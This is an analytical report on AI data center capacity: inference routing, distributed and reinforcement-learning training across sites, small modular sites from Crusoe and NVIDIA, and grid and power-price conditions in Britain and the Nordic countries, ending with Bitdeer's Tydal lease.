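*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Microsoft. A central service picks a region by network delay, distance or current load, and a second router inside the region picks a copy of the model. Some requests, such as those from chatbots, need an answer to begin within a second to a minute, while others, such as summarizing a company's documents overnight, can wait up to 24 hours. The requests that can wait suit a remote site especially well, because they can run whenever chips are free.

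The researchers simulated three US regions running four open models, using more than 10 million real requests. Forecasting demand and moving work between regions and models reduced GPU time by up to 25 percent without missing the response targets. A site also has to store the models it might need. Loading one onto new machines took about 10 minutes from storage in the same region, but about two hours from a distant region.

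Operators can even split a single request between two data centers, with prefill in one and decode in the other. The obstacle is sending the KV cache, the model's stored context, from the first to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast different models generate it. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gbps of KV cache. MiMo-V2-Flash produced less than 5 Gbps, because most of its layers keep only a limited amount of context however long the prompt is. A 512-GPU prefill cluster would need a 3,800 Gbps connection with MiniMax-M2.5, but only about 170 Gbps with Ring-2.5-1T, another model that stores context compactly.

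Moonshot AI then tested the idea on an internal model with a trillion weights. The company sent only long prompts to the separate prefill cluster and kept short ones local. The system handled 54 percent more work than one that used the same type of chip throughout. But the prefill cluster had faster chips, and at equal cost the gain was only about 15 percent. For most small sites, keeping each request in one building is probably simpler.

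### The cost of splitting capacity

Demand goes up and down, so an operator needs more capacity than the average load requires. If requests arrive independently, their random variation grows with the square root of the load. Let *L* be the average load and *k* a constant that depends on how rarely the operator is willing to run out of capacity:

spare capacity at one site = k × √L

spare capacity at four sites = 4 × k × √(L ÷ 4) = 2 × k × √L

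Four equal sites that can't share requests therefore need twice as much spare capacity as one large site with the same total load.

*Beyond Energy* (2026), which models the routing of requests among twelve regions, assumes total capacity of 1.25 times demand. On that assumption, a 100 MW site could carry an average load of 80 MW, with 20 MW to spare. To carry the same load, four isolated sites would need 40 MW of spare capacity, or 120 MW in total. Four isolated 25 MW sites could carry only about 64 MW between them, a fifth less than the single site.

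That example probably exaggerates the problem for a large AI company. Suppose a 25 MW site handles an average of 10,000 requests at once. The standard deviation, the usual size of a random swing, is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 requests. Spare capacity of three standard deviations would be 3 percent of the load, compared with 1.5 percent at a site four times as large. The true figures are higher because real requests vary in length and arrive in bursts, but most spare capacity is needed for other reasons, such as the daily peak. If four sites serve the same time zone, their loads peak together, so dividing the work among them doesn't make the total peak any higher.

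Rerouting helps in both cases. If any site can take any request, random swings partly cancel out, and the four sites together need only as much spare capacity as one site of their combined size. Sites in different time zones can also cover one another's daily peaks. In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined a public record of chatbot conversations from five regions. Load in individual regions varied by factors of 2.88 to 32.64 over the day, but the combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29. Capacity for the combined peak would cost 40.5 percent less than capacity for each region's own peak. Their working system, which must also handle delays and stored context, reduced the total cost by 25 percent.

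For OpenAI or Anthropic, a 25 MW site would join a network that already has more than a gigawatt. It could run nearly full all day and send any excess work elsewhere, so it would need little spare capacity. The site would lose this advantage if a customer's contract or a country's data laws required the work to be done there. Jaiswal and colleagues kept their simulated regions inside the United States to avoid that complication.

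Rerouting a conversation partway through also creates extra work, because the new site doesn't have its KV cache. The new site has to process the whole conversation again or fetch the cache, which can reach tens of gigabytes. Sending 20 GB over a 200 Gbps line takes 0.8 seconds even if the line is otherwise idle. Routers therefore return each conversation to the site that handled it before where possible, and when a site fills up, they redirect new conversations before existing ones.

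### Delay, staffing and security

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that distance from users matters surprisingly little for language models. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber, so a signal would need at least 59 milliseconds to travel the roughly 5,900 km from New York to Oslo and back, and somewhat longer on real cable routes. Xia and colleagues put the delay between distant regions at up to 200 milliseconds. That is too long for a web page that takes tens of milliseconds to produce, but it matters less for an AI model's response, which often takes seconds or tens of seconds.

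Users may still notice the delay before the first word, which often appears within several hundred milliseconds. Delays can also add up for AI agents. If an agent consults software on the user's computer 100 times during a task and each exchange adds 200 milliseconds, the task takes 20 seconds longer, which hardly matters in a job that lasts an hour. Self-driving cars and AI-generated video games need much faster responses, but they are not the main business of either company.

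Staffing costs more per megawatt at a small site because some jobs must be covered whatever the site's size. One post staffed around the clock needs at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five with holidays and illness. If a site needs four such posts and each employee costs $150,000 a year, the annual cost is $3 million, less than 1 percent of what 25 MW of compute would cost at the price Anthropic is paying Nscale. In a colocation building, the operator's existing staff can do some of this work.

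The security risk is harder to estimate. Every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so each additional site is another place where they could be stolen. A thief could copy a 1 TB model over a 10 Gbps connection in less than 15 minutes. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year, independently of the others, ten sites would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one. The risks at real sites are unknown, and they aren't fully independent because one flaw in shared software could expose every site. But more sites do mean more buildings, employees and networks to protect, and sharing a colocation building with other companies adds to the risk. An AI company could keep its most valuable models out of shared buildings, but that would make those sites less useful.

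### Why frontier training needs a large campus

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results, update every copy, and start the next batch together. If one group is slow or fails, all the others wait.

Failures are frequent because there are so many chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, uses a deliberately harsh assumption of one interruption per chip per year. At that rate, a 25 MW site with 7,200 chips would have an interruption about every 73 minutes, and a 1 GW site with 288,000 chips would have one about every two minutes.

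A 25 MW site is also too small to train a frontier model alone in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 10 GW of GB200 racks could complete a training run 100 times as large as Grok 4's in about 100 days. At that rate, the racks could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about a day, and 25 MW of them would need about 400 days. Grok 4's was the largest known training run at the time of the estimate. Newer chips would finish it sooner, but OpenAI and Anthropic presumably want to train their next models with more computation than Grok 4 used.

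Joining many small sites requires very high bandwidth if they exchange complete results after every batch. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10 GW training run for a model with 72 trillion weights, spread across 23 sites of 300 to 800 MW in the eastern United States and linked by 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch would take about 5 seconds, and Epoch AI limited the exchange to another quarter of a second so that communication would add at most 5 percent to the training time.

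The signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the network. Sending the results in the remaining time would require 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI concluded that the run was technically feasible.

The same design would not work with 25 MW sites. Every site has to send and receive results for the whole model, so the bandwidth it needs depends on the size of the model, not the size of the site. Epoch AI gives each GB200 rack 28,800 Gbps of outside connections. Its smallest site, at 300 MW, has about 44 million Gbps and needs 12 million to connect to its two neighbors. A 25 MW site with 127 racks would need the same 12 million but have 3.7 million. A smaller model would need less bandwidth, but each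 small site would still have to carry as much traffic as a large one.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses, because splitting training across sites makes it less reliable and harder to manage and requires permits in several places. It expects them to split training mainly for projects above 10 GW, using sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich considers training across data centers inevitable at the largest scale, according to *multicluster training*.

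### Training with less communication

Distant sites can also train together by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for a set number of steps. Only then do the sites compare weights:

combined change = average over all sites of (weights at last exchange − weights now)

A second calculation uses this change to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the updated version. If the sites exchange weights every 24 steps instead of every step, they send about a twenty-fourth as much data.

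*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced the traffic further. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and compress the changes to four bits per number. Google's researchers found that the method produced models of similar quality with 400 times less bandwidth.

But every site still had to wait for the slowest one, a delay that Decoupled DiLoCo mostly removes. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more influence to those that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later with a fresh copy of the weights. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight independent groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for the conventional method, even when that method could continue without failed chips. The resulting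 models scored about the same on tests of text and images.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, which ordinary links between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for the conventional method.

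Temporary capacity could also speed up training. In one test, Google trained a small model on four groups of chips, with twelve more available part of the time. The extra groups shortened training by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the conventional method. A company could likewise add a small site to a training run while the site's users are asleep.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. DeepSeek V4 has more than 130 times as many weights as the model Google trained across four regions. If the required bandwidth grew in proportion to the number of weights and each step took the same time, a model with 1.2 trillion weights would need 200 to 500 Gbps, which dedicated fiber can easily carry. So communication might not be the problem, but nobody has published a test showing that such a large model would learn as well this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized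 training over the internet scale* explains that training over the ordinary internet remains far behind the frontier. A small site is unlikely to do much of the initial training of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models soon.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually follows that initial training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are called rollouts, and producing them is inference.

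Rollouts usually take up most of each training step in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49 percent for ordinary requests and 58 percent for tasks with longer reasoning. Rollouts take longer still for agents that use software, because the agents have to wait for its results. *PEARL* (2026) describes a test on software bugs in which rollouts took 81.8 percent of the time, even though they ran on four times as many chips as the trainer.

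The trainer still needs closely connected chips, but the rollouts can run elsewhere if the remote chips receive new weights often enough. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2 model this way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rollouts in the United States and Europe, with weights updated after every training step. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts, and its *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* says they used three or four clusters around the world.

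Sending the whole model after every training step would be slow. In Fireworks AI's example, a complete copy is 1,024 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB) and would take almost 15 minutes to send over a 10 Gbps connection. But each step changes very few of the stored numbers, so Fireworks AI usually sends only the differences, which averaged 20.3 GiB and would take about 17 seconds over the same connection. Baseten, which also hosts AI models, reduced an update for a different model from 717 GiB to 1.55 GiB.

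Distance still causes some inefficiency. Remote clusters may have to wait for updated weights, and they may also produce attempts with slightly outdated ones, which can make training less effective. *TensorHub* (2026) used 16 training GPUs in one data center and eight rollout GPUs in another, with a 200 Gbps connection per machine. Better methods of sending the weights shortened each training step from 68 to 60 seconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) did most of its computing on rollout computers scattered around the world, some with consumer GPUs.

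Fireworks AI and Baseten sell these services, so they have an interest in making them look easy. But Cursor's account supports the main claim, and Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, a large model of the kind AI companies sell. So the evidence here is better than the evidence for initial training across distant sites.

Anthropic expected to spend much more on training than on inference in 2026. If much of that training is reinforcement learning, small sites could handle more of its computing than this spending split suggests. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its training consists of rollouts.

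### JLL's forecast for inference

Several accounts of the September talks cited a forecast by the property company JLL that inference will overtake training in 2027. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) estimates that inference used 9 percent of the world's data center capacity in 2025 and training 14 percent. JLL expects inference to use 37 percent and training 13 percent by 2030. The rest, 77 percent in 2025 and 50 percent in 2030, goes to data center work other than AI, which JLL calls traditional workloads.

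JLL expects total capacity to grow from about 103 GW to 200 GW. Training would therefore grow from roughly 14 GW to 26 GW, though its share would fall slightly, and inference would grow eightfold.

The consulting firm McKinsey makes a different estimate in *The future of AI workloads*. The following percentages are calculated from its demand figures, which are in gigawatts.

| Use | JLL, 2025 | JLL, 2030 | McKinsey, 2025 | McKinsey, 2030 |
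|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 GW (9%) | 74 GW (37%) | 21 GW (25%) | 93 GW (43%) |
| Training | 14 GW (14%) | 26 GW (13%) | 23 GW (28%) | 62 GW (28%) |
| Everything else | 79 GW (77%) | 100 GW (50%) | 38 GW (47%) | 64 GW (29%) |

JLL and McKinsey both expect inference to be larger than training by 2030. JLL expects almost three times as much inference as training, and McKinsey expects one and a half times as much. At McKinsey's average growth rates, inference would overtake training in about 2026, a year earlier than JLL expects.

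They disagree even more about 2025, when JLL's figures imply 24 GW of AI computing and McKinsey's imply 44 GW. Epoch AI put all of NVIDIA's AI chips at a little over 10 GW at the end of 2024. Unless other companies' chips and older kinds of AI make up much of the difference, capacity would have to roughly double in a year to match JLL's estimate and quadruple to match McKinsey's, so JLL's starting point looks more plausible. Neither firm explains how it classifies rollouts, which could count as training because of their purpose or inference because of how they run.

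JLL also warns that its forecast depends on AI applications that "do not yet exist at scale". That caution was reasonable in January 2026, but it matters less now because Anthropic's rapid revenue growth since then suggests that at least some of those applications have arrived.

Both firms expect inference to move closer to users to reduce delay. That is a weak reason to move chatbots and coding agents, because generating a response takes much longer than sending it over the network. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* itself ranks a site's distance from customers below how soon the site can get power.

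More inference doesn't necessarily mean smaller sites. JLL expects 80 percent of the world's AI inference to run in fewer than 50 clusters at first. Based on its 2025 figures, those clusters would average at least 150 MW each, about six times the size of the deals OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing.

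## Why a small site can open sooner, and who offers one

OpenAI and Anthropic want 20 or 30 MW sites because these can open sooner. Some existing sites have that much power to spare, so a tenant can avoid the long waits for a grid connection and electrical equipment. A gigawatt campus can answer users' requests just as well.

### What a small site can skip

Suppose a data center has a 60 MW grid connection and its customers have reserved 35 MW. The operator can rent out the other 25 MW without asking the utility for anything, because the lines, transformers and switchgear are already there. Nobody can find a gigawatt this way, since even Colossus 1, an unusually large block of spare capacity, has only a little over 300 MW.

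A small site that doesn't already have power has much less of an advantage. The utility may be able to supply 25 MW from an existing substation, whereas a gigawatt often needs new transmission lines. But the developer still has to buy transformers, and based on the waits Introl reports, a new one takes about two and a half years to arrive, as long as Epoch AI's median for building a whole gigawatt campus. A 25 MW site needs only one or two large transformers, though, so its developer has a better chance of finding them in stock or secondhand.

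Small sites also need fewer workers. Abilene had about 7,000 people on site each day to build 1.2 GW of capacity. By a crude proportional estimate, a 25 MW site would need about 150, which local contractors could plausibly supply.

Permit requirements vary by site. ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026) reports that Crusoe's small sites don't need months of planning, construction and negotiation with residents. That is plausible for modules on an industrial plot with grid power, but a site that burns gas for electricity would usually still need an air permit.

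### How long a small deployment takes

An empty hall in a working data center needs the least work, because the tenant only has to install racks, connect them to the cooling and the network, and test them. Epoch AI allows 150 days for similar work in a new building once the roof is on, so five months is a reasonable guess if the hall's cooling suits the racks and the tenant already has the chips.

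Factory-built modules can save time where a site has power but no suitable building. NVIDIA (2026) explains that in a conventional project, crews install racks and cables on site before they can test the network and the cluster, so a delay in one job holds up the next. With modules, a factory assembles and tests the equipment while crews at the site lay foundations and prepare the power supply.

NVIDIA introduced a design of this kind, DSX POD, in October 2026. Each container holds seven Vera Rubin racks, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). Fourteen containers would therefore use about 25 MW and hold 7,056 GPUs. NVIDIA claims the design cuts deployment time at a prepared site from about six months to two weeks. At its second-quarter average, Anthropic loses about $36 million for each month it waits for 25 MW, so opening five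 and a half months sooner would be worth almost $200 million.

But the two weeks don't include building the containers or preparing the site. NVIDIA says Foxconn will build the first containers in Houston. ServerNews reports that NVIDIA's partners will make the first deliveries in early 2027, which would be too late for a company that needed compute in September 2026.

Crusoe already sells its own modules, called Spark. Crusoe (2026) promises a data center made of them "in as little as three months", but doesn't say when the three months begin. For comparison, Crusoe announced Microsoft's campus at Abilene in March 2026, and the research firm Sacra gives mid-2027 as the target for the campus's first building.

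| Site | What the time covers | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSX POD containers | Installation at a prepared site | As little as 14 days | NVIDIA's claim |
| Spark modules | Delivery of a data center | As little as 3 months | Crusoe's claim |
| Nebius in New Jersey, first 50 MW | Construction and installation | 10 or 11 months | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Microsoft's first building at Abilene | Announcement to opening | About 15 months | Target given by Sacra |
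| OpenAI's first building at Abilene, 103 MW | Land clearing to working chips | About 16 months | Epoch AI's reconstruction |
| A 1 GW campus | Land clearing to 1 GW | 2 to 2.5 years | Epoch AI's median |

The New Jersey site is the most useful comparison for a small deal, because it is finished and only about twice the size. Its builders promised it in four months, but it took more than ten. If a Spark site overran by the same proportion, it would take about eight months, half as long as OpenAI's first building at Abilene.

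That building is a fairer comparison than a whole campus, because large sites open in stages. OpenAI had 103 MW at Abilene after 16 months, four times the capacity of a 25 MW site. A small site built from scratch might therefore save only months. A company can save more time by using halls that already have power, or by avoiding a campus that is stuck waiting for it.

If factory-built modules work as well as their makers claim, they will speed up large campuses too. ServerNews reports that NVIDIA designed DSX POD for customers that want hundreds of megawatts. Crusoe also offers to group its modules into sites of that size.

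### Who has 20 to 30 MW to rent

Colocation operators may have a hall that a customer has left, or power reserved for their next building. If a neocloud's chips are already running and another customer's contract is ending, a new customer can start almost immediately, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. A neocloud that still has to equip a hall may be no faster than a colocation operator, and the customer depends on the neocloud's ability to get chips.

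Former bitcoin mines have large grid connections because mining uses a lot of electricity. Their buildings are less useful for AI, since a miner can shut down when power is expensive and so needs little backup power, and fans are often enough to cool its machines. Converting a mine for AI may mean keeping the substation and replacing most of the rest. TeraWulf, Riot Platforms and Hut 8 have all moved from mining to AI, but their known deals for Anthropic's use range from 191 to 401 MW. Tydal in Norway, another former mining site, is much closer to the size that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing.

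Builders of modular data centers sell equipment that any of these landlords could install. Vertiv and Schneider Electric have sold it for years, and newer companies such as InfraPartners and BluSky AI now do too, according to Forbes' *From Gigawatts To Grab-And-Go* (2026). JLL expects annual sales of modular data centers to grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2030, about 34 percent a year.

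The closest known U.S. example of Anthropic using this much capacity is probably the Lake Mariner campus in New York, where the first 42 MW of a much larger site was running in August. A landlord that opens a campus in stages can therefore offer an AI company a small block early without building a small data center.

### Crusoe's small sites

Crusoe started small in 2018, putting computers near oil and gas sites to use excess energy, at first for cryptocurrency miners, according to TechSpot. It then built the Abilene campus, where, by its own account, OpenAI trained its Astra model. In June 2025 it launched Spark for customers that want computers close to where they collect data, such as hospitals and makers of self-driving vehicles (Crusoe, 2025).

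In March 2026 Crusoe announced a factory for the modules in Brighton, Colorado, and committed more than $200 million to the building and an initial fleet. Forbes reported that a Spark module provides about 1 MW and is a little larger than a shipping container, and that Crusoe hoped to make 100 a year. That would supply four 25 MW sites. By September its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, expected the factory eventually to make up to 1 GW of modules a year, ten times the earlier goal, according to Dina (2026) in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*.

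Crusoe's new valuation was about three times its valuation a year earlier. Its investors include NVIDIA, whose chips Crusoe installs, and SemiAnalysis, which has disputed the most alarming estimates of construction delays and now has a financial interest in a data center builder.

Crusoe says it builds modules mainly for speed. Dina reports the company's claim that they cut on-site construction from years to weeks. In *Going big (and small) in AI infrastructure*, Cavness (2026) adds that they are cheaper than conventional buildings, but gives no prices. Cavness is Crusoe's president, so this is a sales argument as well as a forecast.

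Modules also make Crusoe less dependent on a few huge customers. In June it paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at the customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Crusoe announced that Google has since bought the site. A company with 25 modules and no tenant can truck them to another customer, which it can't do with a half-finished campus.

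Crusoe is still pursuing large sites. It had contracts for more than 6 GW in September, according to TechSpot, up from the 4.9 GW that ServerNews reported in June. It is working with Google on another Texas project and has three more under way in Texas and Missouri. Cavness called the combination of large and small sites a "barbell strategy" in the interview with Forbes. But Crusoe expects most of its own cloud computing to run on Spark, ServerNews reported in September.

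Crusoe's best-documented small site is near Reno, Nevada, on a campus owned by the battery recycler Redwood Materials. The two companies are expanding it from 4 modules to 24, according to BriefGlance's *Crusoe, Redwood Scale AI Compute with Repurposed Batteries*. At Forbes's figure of about 1 MW per module, the expanded site would use roughly 24 MW, which is within the 20 to 30 MW range that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for. The site's solar panels and used car batteries form a 12 MW microgrid, a local power system that can run without the main grid. If every module draws a full megawatt, the companies would have to expand the microgrid or add another power supply.

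The microgrid was available 99.2 percent of the time from June 2025, or about 70 hours of downtime a year. An AI company could send requests elsewhere during those hours, but it would still pay for the idle chips.

Forbes names one Spark customer, the AI video startup Decart, and reports that in March Crusoe was selling all the modules' capacity through its cloud. Under that arrangement, OpenAI or Anthropic would be renting compute from a neocloud rather than leasing a small building. Neither company has publicly taken Spark capacity.

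### NVIDIA's project with the utilities

In February 2026 EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, announced that it was working with NVIDIA, InfraPartners and the warehouse owner Prologis to study small data centers for inference. The partners are considering sites of 5 to 20 MW, at or near substations with spare capacity. Only the largest would reach 20 MW, the bottom of the range OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing seven months later.

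Utilities build substations for the hours of highest demand, so many have unused capacity for the rest of the year. A data center that ran at full power during peak hours could overload the equipment. Under the EPRI plan, operators would send its requests to another site until demand fell. They expect to need this only about 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, according to daily.dev's *Grid flexibility and distributed inference data centers*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

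In February, the plan was to have at least five US pilot sites in development by the end of 2026, according to Intelligent Data Centres. It has since grown to about 25 sites across five utilities, which would provide between 125 and 500 MW in total, according to a summary by daily.dev that gives late 2026 as the target for starting construction. Even with spare power at the substation, the partners allowed most of a year for planning before construction. Some of that time may have gone into organizing a study with several utilities, and a single developer could move faster. But the pilots were still a plan when OpenAI and Anthropic went looking for capacity, and could hardly supply any before 2027.

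### Why 25 MW of spare power may not be usable

An older hall can have plenty of power and still be unable to run current racks. Many colocation halls were built when 10 kW was a generous allowance for one rack. At that density, 25 MW of facility power would supply more than 2,000 racks, but the same power supplies 100 Vera Rubin racks at up to 227 kW each. The hall has enough floor space for them, but the operator has to bring more than 20 times as much power to each rack, and the floor has to carry heavier equipment.

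Cooling is often the bigger job. Air can't remove heat fast enough from racks this dense, so the operator needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers to cool the chips with liquid. Installing them in an occupied building is slow because other customers' computers have to keep running. A change in rack design can delay even a new site, as it did at Core Scientific's site in Denton.

A tenant can avoid some of this by using older, air-cooled servers, which do less work per megawatt. Crusoe's own modules were air-cooled in March, and the company planned a liquid-cooled version for the second half of 2026. Containers could also go beside the old building and use only its grid connection. But the DSX POD containers run on 800-volt direct current, so most older sites would need new equipment to convert their supply.

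The extra cost of a small building matters less than these technical limits. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt. Who Actually Captures It?* puts the cost of AI data centers at close to $100 billion per gigawatt, or $2.5 billion for 25 MW. The powered shell, at $10 million per megawatt, accounts for $250 million of that. If the shell cost 30 percent more because the site was small, the total would rise by 3 percent, or by 6 percent at Parekh's lower estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt.

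Competition could raise the price much more. Crusoe's largest cloud contract, $13 billion over five years, is with the trading firm Jane Street, according to ServerNews. Google has been renting spare capacity from SpaceX. A landlord with 25 MW ready has many possible tenants besides OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could also use up the supply quickly, since four deals of that size would take a year of Crusoe's output under its March plan.

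Small sites do not increase the supply of chips. ServerNews reports that NVIDIA and its suppliers plan to raise production of substrates, the bases on which chips sit, to two and a half times the current level within three years. They also aim to more than quadruple their capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory, by 2028. Until then, a company that rents 25 MW may still have to wait for the roughly 7,000 GPUs needed to fill it. A small site helps most when the chips are ready before the building meant for them. For example, if a Texas campus is late, its tenant could install some of the chips in a spare hall elsewhere, if that hall can power and cool them.

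## Available capacity in the UK and the Nordic countries

The UK has many existing data centers and customers nearby, but its electricity is expensive and new grid connections can take years. The Nordic countries have cheaper power and some sites that already draw tens of megawatts, several of them built for bitcoin mining. CNBC's sources said that Anthropic was looking for capacity in both regions and OpenAI only in the Nordics.

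### Grid connections in Britain

Great Britain used to offer grid connections in the order in which developers applied, so a speculative project could hold a place in the queue for years. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a reform that favors projects that are ready to build and fit the government's energy plans. The reform dealt mainly with power plants and batteries. Requests from data centers and other large users kept growing and reached about 125 GW by mid-2025, more than twice Britain's peak demand. As in Texas, many of those projects will never be built, but they still make it harder for viable projects to get a connection date.

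The shortage is particularly bad in west London, where many of the country's data centers are. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some new housing there might have to wait until 2035 for power, partly because data centers had reserved so much of it.

A tenant can avoid the queue for a grid connection by renting a hall that already has one. London is one of Europe's largest colocation markets, with more than 1 GW of capacity. If 5 percent of that were empty, the vacant space would total about 50 MW, or two deals of the size CNBC reported. But it would probably be spread over many buildings, and many older halls can't power or cool current AI racks.

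The government's main response to the shortage is its AI Growth Zones, areas where it promises faster planning decisions and better access to the grid. It named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025 and has since added others in England, Wales and Scotland. Applicants had to show that a site could reach at least 500 MW, so the policy is meant for campuses at least 20 times the size of a 25 MW deal. An AI company could rent the first hall on one of these campuses, but it would have to wait for the hall to be built.

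### British power prices and Stargate UK

British industrial users have recently paid around 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, among the highest prices in the developed world. At roughly $300 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 25 MW data center would cost about $5.5 million a month, compared with $0.9 million at an American wholesale price of $50. The British price includes network charges and taxes, so the true difference is somewhat smaller.

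How much the extra $4.6 million a month matters depends mostly on how long the tenant stays. Over one year, the total is $55 million. At its second-quarter average, Anthropic loses $36 million for each month it waits for 25 MW, so a British site would be worth the extra cost if it opened about a month and a half before a cheaper one. Over five years, the extra cost is $276 million, and the British site would have to open almost eight months earlier. Expensive power is therefore tolerable in a short contract but becomes a serious problem if the project is meant to last decades.

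In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with NVIDIA and the neocloud Nscale. OpenAI planned to take up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. 8,000 GPUs would need about 28 MW in Vera Rubin racks, and less in the older racks available at the time. The first stage was therefore no larger than the deals CNBC reported a year later, although OpenAI presented it as part of a national project.

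Although Stargate UK's first stage was small, OpenAI put the project on hold in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. That may be why CNBC's sources mentioned OpenAI's interest in the Nordic countries but not in Britain.

Anthropic has other reasons to want British capacity. It has had an office in London since 2023, and in February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the government on using AI in public services. Government departments may want their data processed in the country. But government ties don't make power any cheaper, and OpenAI paused its British project despite signing a similar memorandum in July 2025.

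### Power in the Nordic countries

Norway and Sweden each have several electricity price zones. Their northern zones usually produce more power than they use, and the lines to the south can't carry all of the surplus, so prices in the north are often much lower. A data center can take advantage of these prices by locating there.

Distance from users is a small drawback. The last column below gives the time a signal would take to travel from each place to Frankfurt and back through a straight fiber cable. Real routes are longer, but even twice these times would hardly matter for a chatbot or a coding agent.

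| Country | Main sources of electricity | Obstacles for a new data center | Round trip to Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Hydropower, some wind | Competition for grid capacity | 14 ms from Tydal |
| Sweden | Hydropower, nuclear, wind | Limited transmission between north and south | 19 ms from Luleå |
| Finland | Nuclear, wind, hydropower | Loss of a reduced electricity tax rate | 15 ms from Helsinki |
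| Denmark | Mostly wind | Pause on new grid connection agreements in spring 2026 | 7 ms from Copenhagen |
| Iceland | Hydropower, geothermal | Small grid with no link to other countries | 24 ms from Reykjavik |

The clearest restriction of 2026 is in Denmark, where the grid operator, Energinet, stopped signing new connection agreements while it worked out how to handle requests for many times the country's peak demand. A pause like this makes existing connections more valuable, because a landlord that already has one faces less competition from new sites.

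Finland's tax change matters less, adding a little over €20 per megawatt-hour, or about €0.4 million a month for 25 MW. Iceland can't import electricity in a dry year, and its national power company has cut supplies to large users, including data centers, when reservoirs were low.

In 2025 Norway's government proposed a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency, arguing that they use a lot of power and create few jobs. Existing mining sites could keep their grid connections, and AI customers can pay far more than miners for the same electricity.

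### Tydal, from bitcoin to AI

Tydal, a municipality in central Norway, is the only place in the region where reporting connects Anthropic to a specific building. The site is 25 km from the Swedish border (Evertiq, *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder*, 2026) and belongs to Bitdeer, a bitcoin mining company based in Singapore. Viseth's *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt* ("If you're an electron, Tydal is very central", 2026) reports that the data center's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, sold it to a Chinese cryptocurrency billionaire and is now leading its conversion to AI.

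Bitdeer had power at its Tydal mining site before it had an AI tenant. It had finished the 175 MW site and energized its expansion by November 2025, according to TipRanks. On 30 March 2026 its subsidiary hired a contractor, Data Center Installations, to convert the site for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, TechNode Global reported. This was three months before Bitdeer announced a lease, on 29 June, and it saved time for the eventual tenant. Bitdeer warned that the lease still depended on the tenant's arrangements with customers and suppliers.

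On 4 August, Bitdeer (2026) named the tenant as a subsidiary of the neocloud Volta. Volta is leasing 121 MW of IT capacity for 16 years, for a total of about $4.7 billion. The site will draw an estimated 133 MW, which gives a PUE of 1.1. If all the IT power went to Vera Rubin racks at their full rating, Volta could install about 38,000 GPUs.

In Norway, Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) valued the lease at 55 billion kroner over 16 years, while the Swedish outlet Evertiq valued it at about 45 billion. Evertiq's figure is much closer to Bitdeer's $4.7 billion at that month's exchange rates.

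Bitdeer described Volta's customer only as "a leading AI lab". According to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic and reported that it will pay Volta $10 billion over six years for computing capacity. Neither Anthropic nor Volta had publicly confirmed the contract when The Energy Mag wrote about it.

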